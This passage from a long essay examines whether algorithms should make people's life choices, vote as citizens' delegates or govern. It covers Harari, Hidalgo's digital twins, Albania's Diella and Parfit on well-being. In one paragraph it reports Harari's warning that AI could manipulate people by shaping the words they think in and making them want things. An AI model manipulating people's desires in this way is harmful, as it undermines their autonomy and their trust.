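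They also have to know when to refuse. If each student tossed a coin to decide whether to obey, the average would be about 6.1, which is worse than if they all obeyed. So the value of a right to refuse, at least as measured by results, depends on whether people can tell when the algorithm is wrong about them, which may be difficult. In Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, Harari describes a company that turns down an applicant because of its algorithm's decision and cannot explain why. An applicant who gets no reasons has little chance of spotting a mistake.

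An average also doesn't measure how well a particular person chooses. An algorithm that picks degrees better than the average student may still do worse than a student who has spent a summer working in the job she wants.

Averages are a better test for self-driving cars, because nobody has unusual tastes that make a crash good for them.

### Harari's warning

In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari welcomes algorithms that drive. He says that traffic accidents kill more than a million people a year, almost all because of bad human decisions, and that computers could probably prevent about 90% of the accidents. But he calls it a bad idea to give algorithms the authority to decide what people study, where they live, whom they marry and whom they vote for.

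Harari calls it a "comforting myth" that relying on robots must end in disaster. He finds it far more frightening that they might make better decisions than people do. Religions, plays and novels present life as a series of decisions that a person has to make. Harari imagines Anna Karenina asking Siri whether to stay with her husband or elope with Count Vronsky. Hamlet and Macbeth would be much more comfortable if Google made their decisions, he writes, "but what kind of lives would those be?" He also expects people who stop making decisions to lose the ability to make them, just as drivers who follow Google Maps forget how to get around their own city.

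Harari describes all this as possibilities that people can still do something about. He wants governments to regulate who owns data, and people to put as much money and time into developing the human mind as into improving AI.

Harari's recent warnings are darker. In Jiménez Barca's interview *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he said that AI could be "a great manipulative psychopath", and in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) he said that fascism is not the worst case, because it "is still human". His Oxford lecture bears more directly on premise 2. According to InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026), he argued that AI will produce more and more of the words people think in, and that machines will control people who identify with thoughts made of those words. An algorithm could then know what a person wanted because it had made them want it, so premise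 2 would be true but would be a poor reason to give the algorithm more authority.

### Data about happiness instead of preferences

*Should You Outsource Important Life Decisions to Algorithms?* (Boyd, 2022) discusses *Don't Trust Your Gut*, a book in which the data scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz advises people to consult data on what has made thousands of similar people happy. This version of the argument does not depend on reading anyone's wishes. Baseball teams learned to judge players by statistics instead of instinct, and Stephens-Davidowitz thinks people could choose a spouse or a place to live in much the same way. He does not claim that people can leave such choices entirely to algorithms yet, but says they might in the future.

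This version has an advantage over Harari's because a student may know which career she wants but be wrong about whether she will enjoy it, and people who have already tried that career can help her judge. However, this version assumes that happiness is what makes a life go well, which many people would dispute.

Much of Stephens-Davidowitz's evidence comes from Mappiness, a project whose app asked people at random moments what they were doing and how happy they felt. Reading a book scored just above sleeping and well below gambling. Boyd doubts that people should therefore read less and gamble more, since there is more to life than momentary happiness. The method may also overstate how happy gambling makes people, because the app may reach them while they are playing but not later, when they see how much they have lost.

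Better data could correct some of this, but choosing a spouse would remain difficult. In *Why Data Science Says Most People Get Dating Completely Wrong*, Low (2022) reposts an article in which Stephens-Davidowitz describes an attempt by 85 scientists to predict romantic happiness using data from 43 studies. Low writes that it is easy to predict whom people will find desirable but hard to predict who will be happy together, and Harari's imaginary Google would need to predict the second.

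Boyd has two objections that would apply even if the predictions were excellent. The first is that an algorithm does not care about the person, as a friend or relative does. This doesn't settle the matter when people only want advice, since parents find a thermometer useful even though it doesn't care whether their child has a fever. People who care may also have plans of their own, like the parents who pressured Harari's student. Caring matters more when someone else decides, because if nobody can check whether a choice was best for Ines, she has to rely on the motives of whoever made it.

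Boyd's other objection is that algorithms bring the wrong kind of reason into love. He borrows it from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who considered a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. One hopes he saves her because she is his wife. If he also needs to calculate that saving her produces the most good, he has had "one thought too many". Boyd thinks people would likewise want their partners to have chosen them for reasons that had nothing to do with an algorithm.

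But people can meet through an algorithm and still love each other for ordinary reasons. USC Viterbi's *The Love Algorithm* (2016) reports that 438 people a day married with the help of the dating company eHarmony's algorithms. Presumably few of them loved their spouse for a compatibility score. The algorithm introduced them, as a friend might have done, and they found their own reasons afterwards. (The article adds that couples who met on eHarmony divorced about half as often as others, but people who sign up to look for a spouse may be keener on marriage to begin with.)

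This reply works for introductions, but the couple in Harari's example already know each other. If the man who consults Google marries his boyfriend because of the 87% figure, the boyfriend has some right to feel slighted. Suppose Google instead pointed out that the man had slept better and laughed more since they met. He could recognise those as his own reasons and decide to marry because of them, with Google only advising him. Boyd accepts that people may use data about others to inform their choices, so he need not object to this.

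### Would liberalism survive?

Daniel First, then a data science student at Columbia, replied to Harari in *AI & Society* with *Will big data algorithms dismantle the foundations of liberalism?* Harari uses "liberalism" to mean a society that respects people's freedom to choose. Harari expects people to give up their choices voluntarily at first, but later the state might ask why it should let a fallible parent pick a school when Google knows where the child would do best.

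According to First, people will not leave such decisions to algorithms because they have no reason to trust them. In an interview with Columbia University, he points out that companies design algorithms for profit, and that Facebook personalises its news feed to keep people on the site, "not to make you a better person". This prediction is doubtful, since people keep using Facebook and Google Maps whatever their owners' motives. His point works better as an argument that people ought not to leave such decisions to algorithms. It also counts against premise 3, because an algorithm that has more information about a person will choose better for that person only if it is designed to.

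First also thinks that nobody will be able to build algorithms for most life decisions, because the relevant facts are unique to each person's situation. Algorithms are good at short-term predictions in stable conditions, such as whether a customer will close a bank account within a year. It is much harder to predict whether someone will be happy as a doctor in ten years, because the person and society will both change and much depends on family and friends. Part of this argument is out of date, since a language model can use a student's description of her family and friends, which older systems could not easily do. But it still can't observe what she will be like after ten years in medicine.

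Even with perfect predictions, somebody would have to tell the algorithm what to aim for. A hockey league, First writes, asked a friend of his for the best schedule of games, but had not decided whether "best" meant less travel for the players, more revenue for the league or more enjoyment for the fans. Most people have not settled what their lives should maximise either, and many would find the question odd.

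First expects algorithms to rank people's options by relevance and point out information they might have missed, rather than decide for them. He also argues that liberalism would survive even if computers could make many of people's decisions. Medical law gives one reason to agree, since a competent patient can refuse treatment whether or not she knows best. If other freedoms work the same way, premise 1 is false, and a better-informed algorithm does not threaten them.

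Harari's account of humanism makes premise 1 look more secure than it is. He sums up humanist ethics as "if it feels good, do it". Humanists UK's *Yuval Noah Harari and ‘liberal humanism’* replies that even what he calls liberal humanism differs significantly from what "humanism" usually means. People who value freedom for reasons other than the wisdom of their feelings need not give it up when they learn that feelings are often mistaken.

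### Are organisms algorithms?

Other critics attack the biology behind premise 2. Scientists use computation to model some of what brains do, but that doesn't show that a whole person is an algorithm, or that a model of fear captures what it is like to be afraid. An algorithm also gets its purpose from whoever designs or uses it, whereas the baboon's desire for the bananas is its own.

Smith (2021) argues in *You Are Not An Algorithm* that people let algorithmic technologies structure so much of their lives that their lives become partly algorithmic, but that this does not change what people are. If he is right, better predictions don't necessarily reflect deeper knowledge of a person. Someone who listens only to the songs an app recommends is easy to predict, but her choices may give the app very little information about her taste in music.

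Harari admits in his 2017 talk that scientists are still very far from understanding the brain, and even further from the mind. If organisms turn out not to be algorithms, he says, "all this dream will turn out to be a fantasy". He concedes too much, because a shop can predict what its customers will buy without a theory of what a human being is. Premise 2 could therefore be true even if the biology is wrong.

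The biology would not be enough to prove premise 2 either. Even if Ines were an algorithm, more data might help predict that she would drive to work without showing whether she preferred the car or was too lazy to cycle. Anyone choosing for her would need to know which.

### Where the objections strike

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Those who think people should decide for themselves even when an algorithm would decide better reject premise 1, because they do not think authority over one's life depends on self-knowledge. Studies of how well algorithms predict what people want test premise 2.

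Premise 3 is false if people sometimes want what harms them, because an algorithm that knew their wishes perfectly could make them worse off by granting those wishes. It is also false if some values can't be measured on a common scale, because there may be no better choice for the algorithm to find, however much it knows.

Evidence that people lose skill and judgement when they hand over decisions does not refute any of the premises. That loss may even help make premise 2 true, but it makes the algorithm's advantage less impressive, because the algorithm would be outperforming people who had become worse at choosing by relying on it.

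## The case for algorithms that vote or govern

Some writers welcome letting algorithms decide whom people vote for, which Harari called a bad idea, and some would have software cast the votes or make the laws. In one proposal, every citizen has an AI delegate that uses information about that citizen to vote as they would. In another, a single algorithm governs everybody. It would have to work out what the country should do, but it might not need to be able to predict anyone's vote.

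### A senate with as many members as citizens

The physicist César Hidalgo proposed *augmented democracy* in a 2018 TED talk. He starts from low turnout. By his figures, the median turnout in presidential elections around the world was 67% over 30 years, and only 24% of New Yorkers voted in a recent election for mayor. If people voted directly on every law, citizens who already skip elections would have far more votes to cast. In one two-year term, the US Congress considered more than 9,000 bills and passed more than 300 laws.

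On *Augmented Democracy*, the website Hidalgo set up to answer questions about the talk, he cites an experiment in which Madrid let its residents decide how to spend 30 million euros. Only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes. He concludes that people have plenty of ways to communicate but too little time and attention to use them.

Elected representatives follow the issues on everyone else's behalf, but voters must accept or reject each representative's positions as a package. Suppose five voters choose between a Red party and a Blue party that disagree on three issues. Each voter picks the party he or she agrees with on most issues.

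| Voter | Trains | Housing | Prisons | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 2 | Blue | Red | Blue | Blue |
| 3 | Blue | Blue | Red | Blue |
| 4 | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| 5 | Red | Red | Red | Red |

Suppose five voters choose between two parties, and Blue beats Red by three votes to two. Blue carries out its programme, although three of the five voters prefer Red's policy on trains, three prefer it on housing and three prefer it on prisons. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. If each voter had a delegate that voted issue by issue, Red's policy would win on all three issues.

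In Hidalgo's system, a citizen creates a digital twin and gives it data, such as survey answers, reading habits or social media posts. She chooses a prediction algorithm from an open market and can change it whenever she likes. The algorithm compares what it has learned about her with the text of a bill and predicts how she would vote, and she corrects it when it is wrong. She can leave it on autopilot, approve each vote herself, or choose something in between. Hidalgo doesn't want one company to hold everyone's political profile, so people would keep their data in their own stores and the algorithms would run there. He models this on email, which many organisations run without any one of them controlling it.

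He also describes the system as a dial. If every twin simply copied the vote of its owner's representative, he says, the result would be exactly today's democracy, and people could then turn the dial as far as they liked. (This is true only where districts have equal populations. The US Senate gives Wyoming as many votes as California, so counting citizens' twins would change many of its results.)

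Hidalgo is more cautious than the talk makes him sound. He wants unofficial trials in universities, libraries and non-profits, where the votes would not be binding, and doesn't propose to replace existing democracies. He thought the software of the time was far from ready, citing Alexa's failure to understand his requests for songs in Spanish. Language models have removed that obstacle, but predicting how a particular person would vote on a bill is harder than understanding the bill.

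### What the packages are for

Voting issue by issue can produce a set of policies that no government could carry out together, even when each voter's own plan is workable. Suppose Anna wants lower taxes and the same public services, and would borrow to pay for them. Ben wants the same services and no borrowing, and would accept higher taxes. Carla wants lower taxes and no borrowing, and would cut services. If their delegates vote separately on cutting taxes, keeping services and ending borrowing, all three measures pass by two votes to one.

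A party that drew up a budget would have had to give up one of the three. Critics say that democracy depends on compromise, and Hidalgo answers that legislators could rewrite an unpopular bill until enough twins supported it. That works for a single bill, but it doesn't stop popular bills from contradicting one another. The twins could vote on whole budgets instead, but then somebody would have to write them, and citizens would again be choosing between packages.

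Lechterman's broader complaint, in *The Perfect Politician*, is that Hidalgo treats politicians as a mechanism for processing preferences, when a good politician also finds experts, negotiates and exercises moral judgement. Leaving this to professionals frees everyone else to do the work they are best at. Lechterman also fears that direct democracy, automated or not, would favour citizens with more education and leisure. Delegates might reduce that advantage, since a busy nurse's delegate could read as many bills as a retired lawyer's. But the lawyer would still have more time to train hers and notice its mistakes.

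### How much the delegate does alone

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes nearly the same system as Hidalgo but hopes to see it govern. Each citizen's agent would vote on every legislative proposal, and its owner would decide how much freedom to give it and when to step in. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer, who works for a client but knows more about the subject. This expertise creates a problem that a simple copy of the citizen would not have. If a citizen wants rent control but her agent's expertise suggests it would raise her rent, the agent has to choose between voting for the policy she asked for and voting for the result she hoped it would achieve.

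Lavi sets aside errors and bias, assuming engineers will fix them, and considers what would still worry people. One worry is populism, because people who give opinions without having to put them into practice may be irresponsible, and agents that learn from online media may pick up propaganda. Lavi proposes a constitution that makes basic principles hard to change, and suggests that citizens might also choose their agents' sources. The constitution would help, but letting citizens choose the sources might make things worse, because people who believe propaganda would presumably choose it.

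Another worry is privacy. Lavi replies that armies and banks already protect valuable secrets online, that people care less than they used to about keeping their politics private, and that they may not need to once power is widely shared. But the secret ballot protects people from employers as well as governments. A worker can tell her boss that she voted his way, and he can't check. If a delegate voted for her, it would have a record of how she voted, and probably of why, and her boss could ask to see it.

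Lavi's main worry is that only powerful people could set up the system, and it would take their power away. Lavi calls this almost paradoxical and answers with a version of Pascal's wager, in which the model has at least a small chance of being used if somebody develops it and no chance otherwise. This is a reason to do research on delegates, but it gives a country no reason to adopt them.

A Swiss plan gives the delegates less authority. According to Swissinfo's *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond*, the economists Hans Gersbach and César Martinelli propose two rounds of voting in referendums. Digital twins vote first, and the authorities publish the non-binding result. After a public debate, citizens vote and can change their twins' choices. Martinelli hopes this will help with local questions, which the media neglect. He compares the first round to an informed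 survey and stresses that people would still make the final decisions.

The twins' role depends on what happens when people do nothing in the second round. If their twins' votes lapse, the twins have only given advice. If the votes stand, the twins act unless someone objects, and at low turnouts they would cast most of the votes. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has New York's 24% turnout. The 240 people who vote reject a plan by 144 to 96. The other 760 leave it to their twins, which support it by 418 to 342. The plan passes by 514 to 486, although 60% of the people who voted themselves opposed it.

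This result isn't obviously wrong. The 760 are citizens too, and those who turn out for local votes may be unusual. But some of the 760 might have changed their minds during the debate, which began after their twins had voted. Gersbach's other idea avoids this problem by having a random but representative group of citizens vote first. Their result could start a debate in much the same way, without digital twins.

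In their AI Frontiers essay on political proxies, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the delegate consult its owner when her past votes and conversations don't make her position clear. It could also test itself by guessing her answer to a new question, real or invented, and checking with her. The results would show her how reliable it is and help it adjust how often it consults her. Some people will tolerate more mistakes than others, so each owner would decide how often it should ask.

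This seems the most sensible of these designs, because it saves people's attention for the questions where the delegate needs it. But it protects them only from mistakes the delegate suspects it is making. Suppose 52% of citizens favour a bill. If the delegates get one vote in ten wrong, among supporters and opponents alike, about 51.6% of their votes will be in favour and the bill will still pass. Now suppose they recognise every opponent but mistake one supporter in ten for an opponent. They are right about nearly 95% of people, up from 90%, but only 46.8% of their votes are in favour, so the bill fails.

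Random errors largely cancel out in a big electorate, but errors in the same direction don't. Such errors are likely if most delegates run on a few companies' models, since each model may lean towards its own default position. An owner who checked her delegate's record would probably find it excellent. To discover the bias, someone would have to compare the delegates' total with a real vote by a random sample of citizens.

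Schneier and Sanders imagine ballots with hundreds of questions, since people with delegates could answer far more of them. But *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, warns that generative AI also makes it easier to create ballot initiatives, mobilise supporters and persuade voters. Citizens might get help reading proposals but also have many more to read.

### Shareholders as a test

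Voting algorithms come closest to real use in company votes. Many people own shares through mutual funds, and the fund's manager votes on their behalf without knowing much about what they want. Some large managers now let investors choose a voting policy, but only from preset packages, such as one that favours environmental proposals or follows religious guidelines. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2% of eligible investors took up the offer in a pilot by the fund company Vanguard.

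Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative instead. An investor might support most climate proposals but make an exception for the industry she works in, and no ready-made policy would capture that. The representative would learn her views from multiple-choice questions and from her explanations in her own words. For each proposal, it would estimate the probability that she would approve. The fund would then weight every investor's estimate by the money he or she had put in:

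support = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the first investor approves, v₁ is that investor's share of the money in the fund, and so on for each of the n investors. Suppose a fund has three investors. Omar owns 60% of it and has a 0.4 probability of approving, Ines owns 30% and has a 0.9 probability, and Greta owns 10% and has a 0.8 probability. Support is 0.24 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.59, so the fund votes yes.

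The researchers also allow the fund to round each probability to a definite yes or no before adding them up. Omar then counts as a no and the other two as a yes, so support falls to 0.40 and the fund votes no, even though the predictions are the same. Rounding loses information by treating Omar's 0.4 as a certain no, but it also gives him a single definite vote, as a real ballot would. Somebody at the fund has to choose between the two methods, and few investors would ever hear about the choice.

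Shareholder voting is a good place to try delegates. Researchers can ask investors how they would vote on past proposals and check the delegates' predictions against their answers. Mistakes do limited harm, and an investor who dislikes the system can sell their shares more easily than a citizen can leave the country. Fulay and colleagues hope that representatives will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had time to study each proposal, but predictions of these informed preferences would be much harder to check.

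Their plan is still a proposal. JPMorgan's asset-management arm uses an AI platform, Proxy IQ, to help it vote the shares it manages. The platform speeds up voting by the manager, which already holds the votes, but doesn't give each client a delegate.

### Voting on what is fair to others

Even a perfect record with shareholders would not settle whether delegates should vote on laws. Ines bears most of the consequences when she chooses a treatment, but her vote helps impose a rule on people who may have voted against it, so she also has to consider whether the rule is fair to them.

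Suppose Ines's town can afford either a railway station near her house or ramps that would let children in wheelchairs into its schools. The station is best for her, but she votes for the ramps because she thinks the children have a stronger claim to the money. A delegate that had learned from her years of commuting would correctly predict how she wants to travel, but it would wrongly vote for the station.

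If everyone's delegate made that mistake, the results could be very unfair. For example, 100 people might vote on moving a waste depot. The move would save 60 of them €10 a year each and cost the other 40, who live near the new site, €50 each. If everyone votes for what is best for themselves, the move passes by 60 to 40, although it costs the losers €2,000 in total and saves the winners only €600. If just eleven of the winners think the move is unfair and vote against it, it fails.

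The problem is worst for what the writer Jamie Susskind calls *data democracy*. As Lechterman describes it, a system would collect data on people's travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates, and use it to supplement or replace voting. Such data would give a fuller picture of people's inclinations than an occasional ballot. But what people do on impulse may be a poor guide to what they value, and their purchases don't show what they think strangers deserve. Some people also want to dominate or abuse others, and a fair system probably shouldn't count those preferences equally.

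A better delegate would learn Ines's political and moral opinions along with her habits, and might correctly predict that she would choose the ramps. But she may not have an opinion yet. She might form one at a public meeting, after a father describes carrying his daughter up the school steps. Lechterman notes that many democratic theorists think people develop and test their preferences by exchanging reasons in public. Schneier and Sanders agree that political preferences come from education, discussion and debate, and worry that people who let their proxies argue for them will lose the habit.

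So when Ines has no settled view, her delegate should do more than ask for a yes or no. It could tell her who would gain, who would lose, and what the losers say about it. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critique of Schneier and Sanders, argues that treating democracy as an information system wrongly assumes that disagreements will end once everyone has good data. The warning is fair, because people in town who knew exactly what the station and the ramps would cost could still disagree about which to build.

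### One algorithm for everyone

Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", a single algorithm that rules without predicting or adding up votes. It has studied everything people have ever digitised. Although it knows what citizens want, it follows its own judgment of what justice and the common good require, and it can ignore a preference that rests on hatred. Arandjelović, in *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, thinks people should consider using AI to replace democracy with something better, instead of only repairing it.

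In a 2021 IE University survey cited by Lechterman, 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. These answers may reflect disgust with politicians more than confidence in software. The AI candidates at the time were simple chatbots, such as Alisa, which was put forward against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and SAM in New Zealand.

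Lechterman grants that software doesn't get tired and is hard to bribe. But he points out that elected officials also manage staff, sit on committees, attend ceremonies and strike deals with one another, and he finds it inconceivable that a chatbot could do all this without human supervision. This objection gets weaker as AI agents take on longer and more varied work, and it doesn't apply to the algocrat, which Lechterman imagines as far more capable than any chatbot.

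Political philosophers discussed the human version of this idea long before AI made it topical. David Estlund named rule by the wise *epistocracy*, and the term now usually covers any rule by those most likely to make correct decisions. A moderate epistocracy might give extra votes to citizens who pass a test of political knowledge. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) considers an AI more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by such a system.

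According to the *demographic objection* to epistocracy, people who pass a knowledge test will tend to be those who already have money and education, and they will make laws that suit them. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* replies that some forms of epistocracy escape this objection, and that the objection relies on questionable empirical assumptions when applied to the others. Under an AI ruler, no group of citizens has more votes than another, because citizens do not vote.

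The AI may still favour some groups if it learned from their writing. Lechterman suggests that a truly intelligent AI ruler would correct for this because it would have read all the feminist and postcolonial criticism of such biases. That is optimistic, since many people keep their biases even after reading about them.

Another objection is that unequal power is insulting, because giving some citizens more votes than others implies that they are wiser or matter more. Lechterman doubts that this counts against the algocrat, because it isn't a member of society and would not look down on anyone. He and Donahue seem right as long as no human controls the machine. If a company or a party can adjust it, some citizens have far more power than the rest, and the objection fully applies.

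Critics also object that epistocracy cannot be put into practice. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that there is no way to identify politically competent voters. An AI is easier to test than an electorate, because researchers could give it thousands of past decisions and compare its forecasts with what happened. But an accurate forecast of how many people a policy will imprison doesn't show whether the policy is just. To test the AI's judgement of justice, researchers would need their own answers, and the AI would pass by matching those answers, as METHAD did by agreeing with ethicists.

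If two companies offered AI rulers that disagreed about prisons, people would have to use their own judgement to choose between them. Donahue can reply that he only asks what would follow if an AI were more likely to be correct, which is a legitimate question for a philosopher. But a country deciding whether to hand over power would need to know that the AI met this condition, so the objection still applies in practice.

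The final issue is accountability. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate government needs informed consent and an equal share in collective control. Language models have no moral responsibility for their outputs, so citizens cannot meaningfully hold them to account. The philosopher John Danaher says the problem is opacity, meaning that people cannot follow how the algorithm reaches its decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity does not undermine legitimacy by itself, but does when it leads to violations of the public's rights.

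Few people can follow a central bank's models, but the public tolerates them because it can challenge the bank's decisions and replace its leaders. An AI ruler could publish its reasons and hear appeals. It is harder to decide whether citizens should be able to dismiss it. That power would give them the final say, but they would then have to judge whether the AI governs well. Without it, they would have no remedy when the AI is wrong.

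### A people's moral achievements

Donahue does not conclude that AI should rule. He thinks the failure of the popular objections shows that philosophers have overlooked a deeper one, which he calls the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. He argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

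Suppose a country argues about the death penalty for thirty years and then votes to abolish it. Its people can be proud of having done this together. If an AI ruler had abolished it in the first year, the law would be just as good and would have come sooner, but the people could take no credit for it.

A people can achieve some moral things outside politics, for instance by giving to charity or looking after refugees, but others need a law. Charities could buy the freedom of individual slaves but could not abolish slavery. Donahue's distinction between a people and its members also deals with the complaint that one vote among millions achieves nothing. A football team can win a match even if no player could have won it alone and one of them played badly.

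The harm that self-government allows is harder to justify. In the example, the state went on executing prisoners for thirty years while the people made up their minds. It would be difficult to explain to one of those prisoners that his death was part of what a collective achievement required. The chance to do right must include a real chance of doing wrong, and the people who suffer from the wrong often have no vote, like foreigners and children. Donahue has identified something people would lose under even a perfect ruler, but his objection would be decisive only if that loss were greater than every injustice the ruler could prevent, which is hard to believe of the worst injustices.

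The objection has more force in ordinary cases, where a slower or slightly worse decision does little harm. It also leaves room for AI to advise, since a people that acts on a good argument from a machine has still acted. Donahue aims the objection at epistocracy, but it also counts against delegates that vote without their owners' involvement. If everyone's delegate voted to abolish the death penalty while its owner slept, the result would match what the people wanted, but they would have done very little.

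Lechterman considers the similar idea that people would feel alienated in a world they had no part in making. He says it is unclear how much weight this deserves, and that many people might accept the alienation in exchange for much less injustice. He concludes that if democracy is valuable only for its results, and the algocrat's technical problems can be solved, we would be morally obliged to hand power to it. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to explain what else makes democracy valuable. Donahue gives one of the few answers that would still apply if the algocrat were always right.

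### Albania's AI minister

Albania has already given software a ministerial title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI avatar called Diella would decide which private suppliers get government contracts. Schmidt and Sorota, in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, value these contracts at over $1 billion a year. Albania has long had trouble with corruption in public contracting, and the government presented Diella as a remedy. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* that the state's information technology agency had built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI before the government made it a minister.

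This is much less than rule by algorithm, though Schmidt and Sorota call it the first real step in that direction. They object that algorithms can make a process efficient but cannot decide between competing values. Choosing a supplier suits a machine fairly well, because much of the work is checking bids against a standard. As with the hospital's rule on treatments, officials make the value judgements earlier, when they write the standard.

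Corruption can also occur before the bids are evaluated. Suppose an official wants a friend's company to supply the army's boots and writes into the tender a type of sole that only that company makes. Even an incorruptible evaluator will give the friend the contract, because only the friend's bid meets the requirements. Lechterman may be right that software is hard to bribe, but the people who write the tenders and maintain the software can be bribed as easily as before.

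A year later, the agency that built Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says the investigation also concerns collaboration with a criminal group. These allegations against the agency don't show that Diella awarded any contract improperly, but they show why an honest evaluator is not enough when citizens have reason to distrust the people behind it.

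Rama was still defending the project in September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). It is less clear whom Diella makes accountable. A presidential decree of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, so a person does answer for the system as a whole. But a company that loses a contract also needs an official who can explain the decision, reverse it and take the blame if it was wrong. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions, and Albania does not answer that question by giving the software a minister's title.

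## The objection that getting what one prefers is not always best

An algorithm that picked Ines's career and a delegate that voted in her name would both try to give her what she prefers. Harari's argument assumes that this would also be best for her. That assumption is almost trivially true under one theory of well-being, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they prefer. An algorithm that knew Ines's preferences would then only have to work out how to satisfy them. But if the theory is false, she could get everything she prefers and be worse off as a result.

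### Pleasure, preference and lists of goods

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three kinds. According to *hedonistic* theories, the best life for a person is the happiest one. According to *desire-fulfilment* theories, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. According to *objective list* theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge, developing their abilities and being a good parent.

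Economists have mostly worked with preferences, partly for practical reasons. Pleasure is hard to measure because it is inside people's heads, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains, but anyone can observe what people choose and how much they pay. Software companies have much the same reason to rely on clicks.

There is also a philosophical reason to favour preferences over pleasure. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she lay there unaware that none of it was real. If only pleasure mattered, she should plug herself in for life. Many people would refuse, because they want to write a novel and not merely to feel as if they had. Parfit mentions a real case. Near the end of his life Freud refused painkillers, because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric.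 An algorithm that maximised his pleasure would have drugged him. (Hedonists reply that people who care about real achievements usually end up enjoying life more than people who chase pleasure, so the reluctance to plug in may itself be a habit that serves pleasure.)

But the preference theory must be revised before anyone could build it into a machine. Suppose Ines meets a stranger with a deadly disease and strongly hopes he will recover. Years later he recovers, but she never hears of it. Parfit thinks it implausible that the stranger's recovery made Ines's life go better, so he considers a version of the theory that counts only desires about one's own life. An algorithm using that version would have to separate Ines's preferences about her own life from those about the rest of the world, and her wish to take the train for the sake of the climate is hard to classify.

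Parfit's example of an addictive drug causes more trouble. Someone injects Ines with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. Every morning afterwards she wakes with a very strong desire for another dose, and she always has one available. Suppose her wish not to be an addict has a strength of 1,000 and each morning's desire has a strength of 10. If one adds the strengths of her fulfilled desires and subtracts those of her unfulfilled ones, the drug has made her life better by the 101st morning. Parfit does not find this credible and suggests counting only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of it. Ines would prefer a life without the addiction, so by this measure the drug has made her life worse. An app that makes people want to check it forty times a day, and lets them do so, does well by the first measure and possibly very badly by the second.

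Global preferences can still be strange. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A desire theorist has to say that counting grass is the best life for her. An objective list theorist can say that she is wasting her talent, but then has to explain who decides what goes on the list. Critics call such theories élitist because they imply that some things are good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One compromise is that the goods on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that accepting a theory of well-being does not give anyone permission to interfere. One could think the grass-counter's life is going badly and still think everyone should leave her alone.

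Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. But even if the preference theory is roughly correct, the case for the algorithm faces a problem, because people's actual preferences can be flawed in ways that nearly all these theories recognise.

### Bleach, clean water and a spinal injury

Most simply, getting what one prefers can be bad when the preference rests on a false belief. In a LessWrong post on idealised preferences, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains water, but it contains bleach. A program that predicted his next action perfectly would predict that he drinks it. Ignorance can also leave a person without a preference she would benefit from having. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. An algorithm that served only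 his existing wants would never bring him pineapple.

People can also adapt their preferences to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster compared such people to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty often learn to want little, so measuring well-being by satisfied desires makes them seem better off than they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They felt no anger about their condition until a government programme encouraged them to see it as unjust. An algorithm that allocated public money according to how strongly people wanted things might have given a rich suburb a second swimming pool before it gave these women a well.

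Finally, people wrongly predict how they will feel. Someone may say for years that she would rather be dead than live with a serious spinal cord injury. But many people who suffer such an injury find their lives better than they expected, as Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*. She may know the medical facts, including exactly which movements she would lose, and still misjudge how she would feel a few years later, because she underestimates how far people adapt.

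Adaptation is a reason to distrust the village women's contentment, but it is also why the injured woman's later view deserves more trust than her earlier one. An algorithm would need some way to tell these cases apart. One difference is that the injured woman can compare life with and without her injury, while someone who has never had clean water cannot make that kind of comparison. Checking for this helps but isn't enough, because a man who has been poor for twenty years may remember better times well and still have stopped wanting them back.

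### Asking a better-informed self

The natural reply is that an algorithm should follow people's informed preferences instead of their actual ones, so the man with the bleach would get water.

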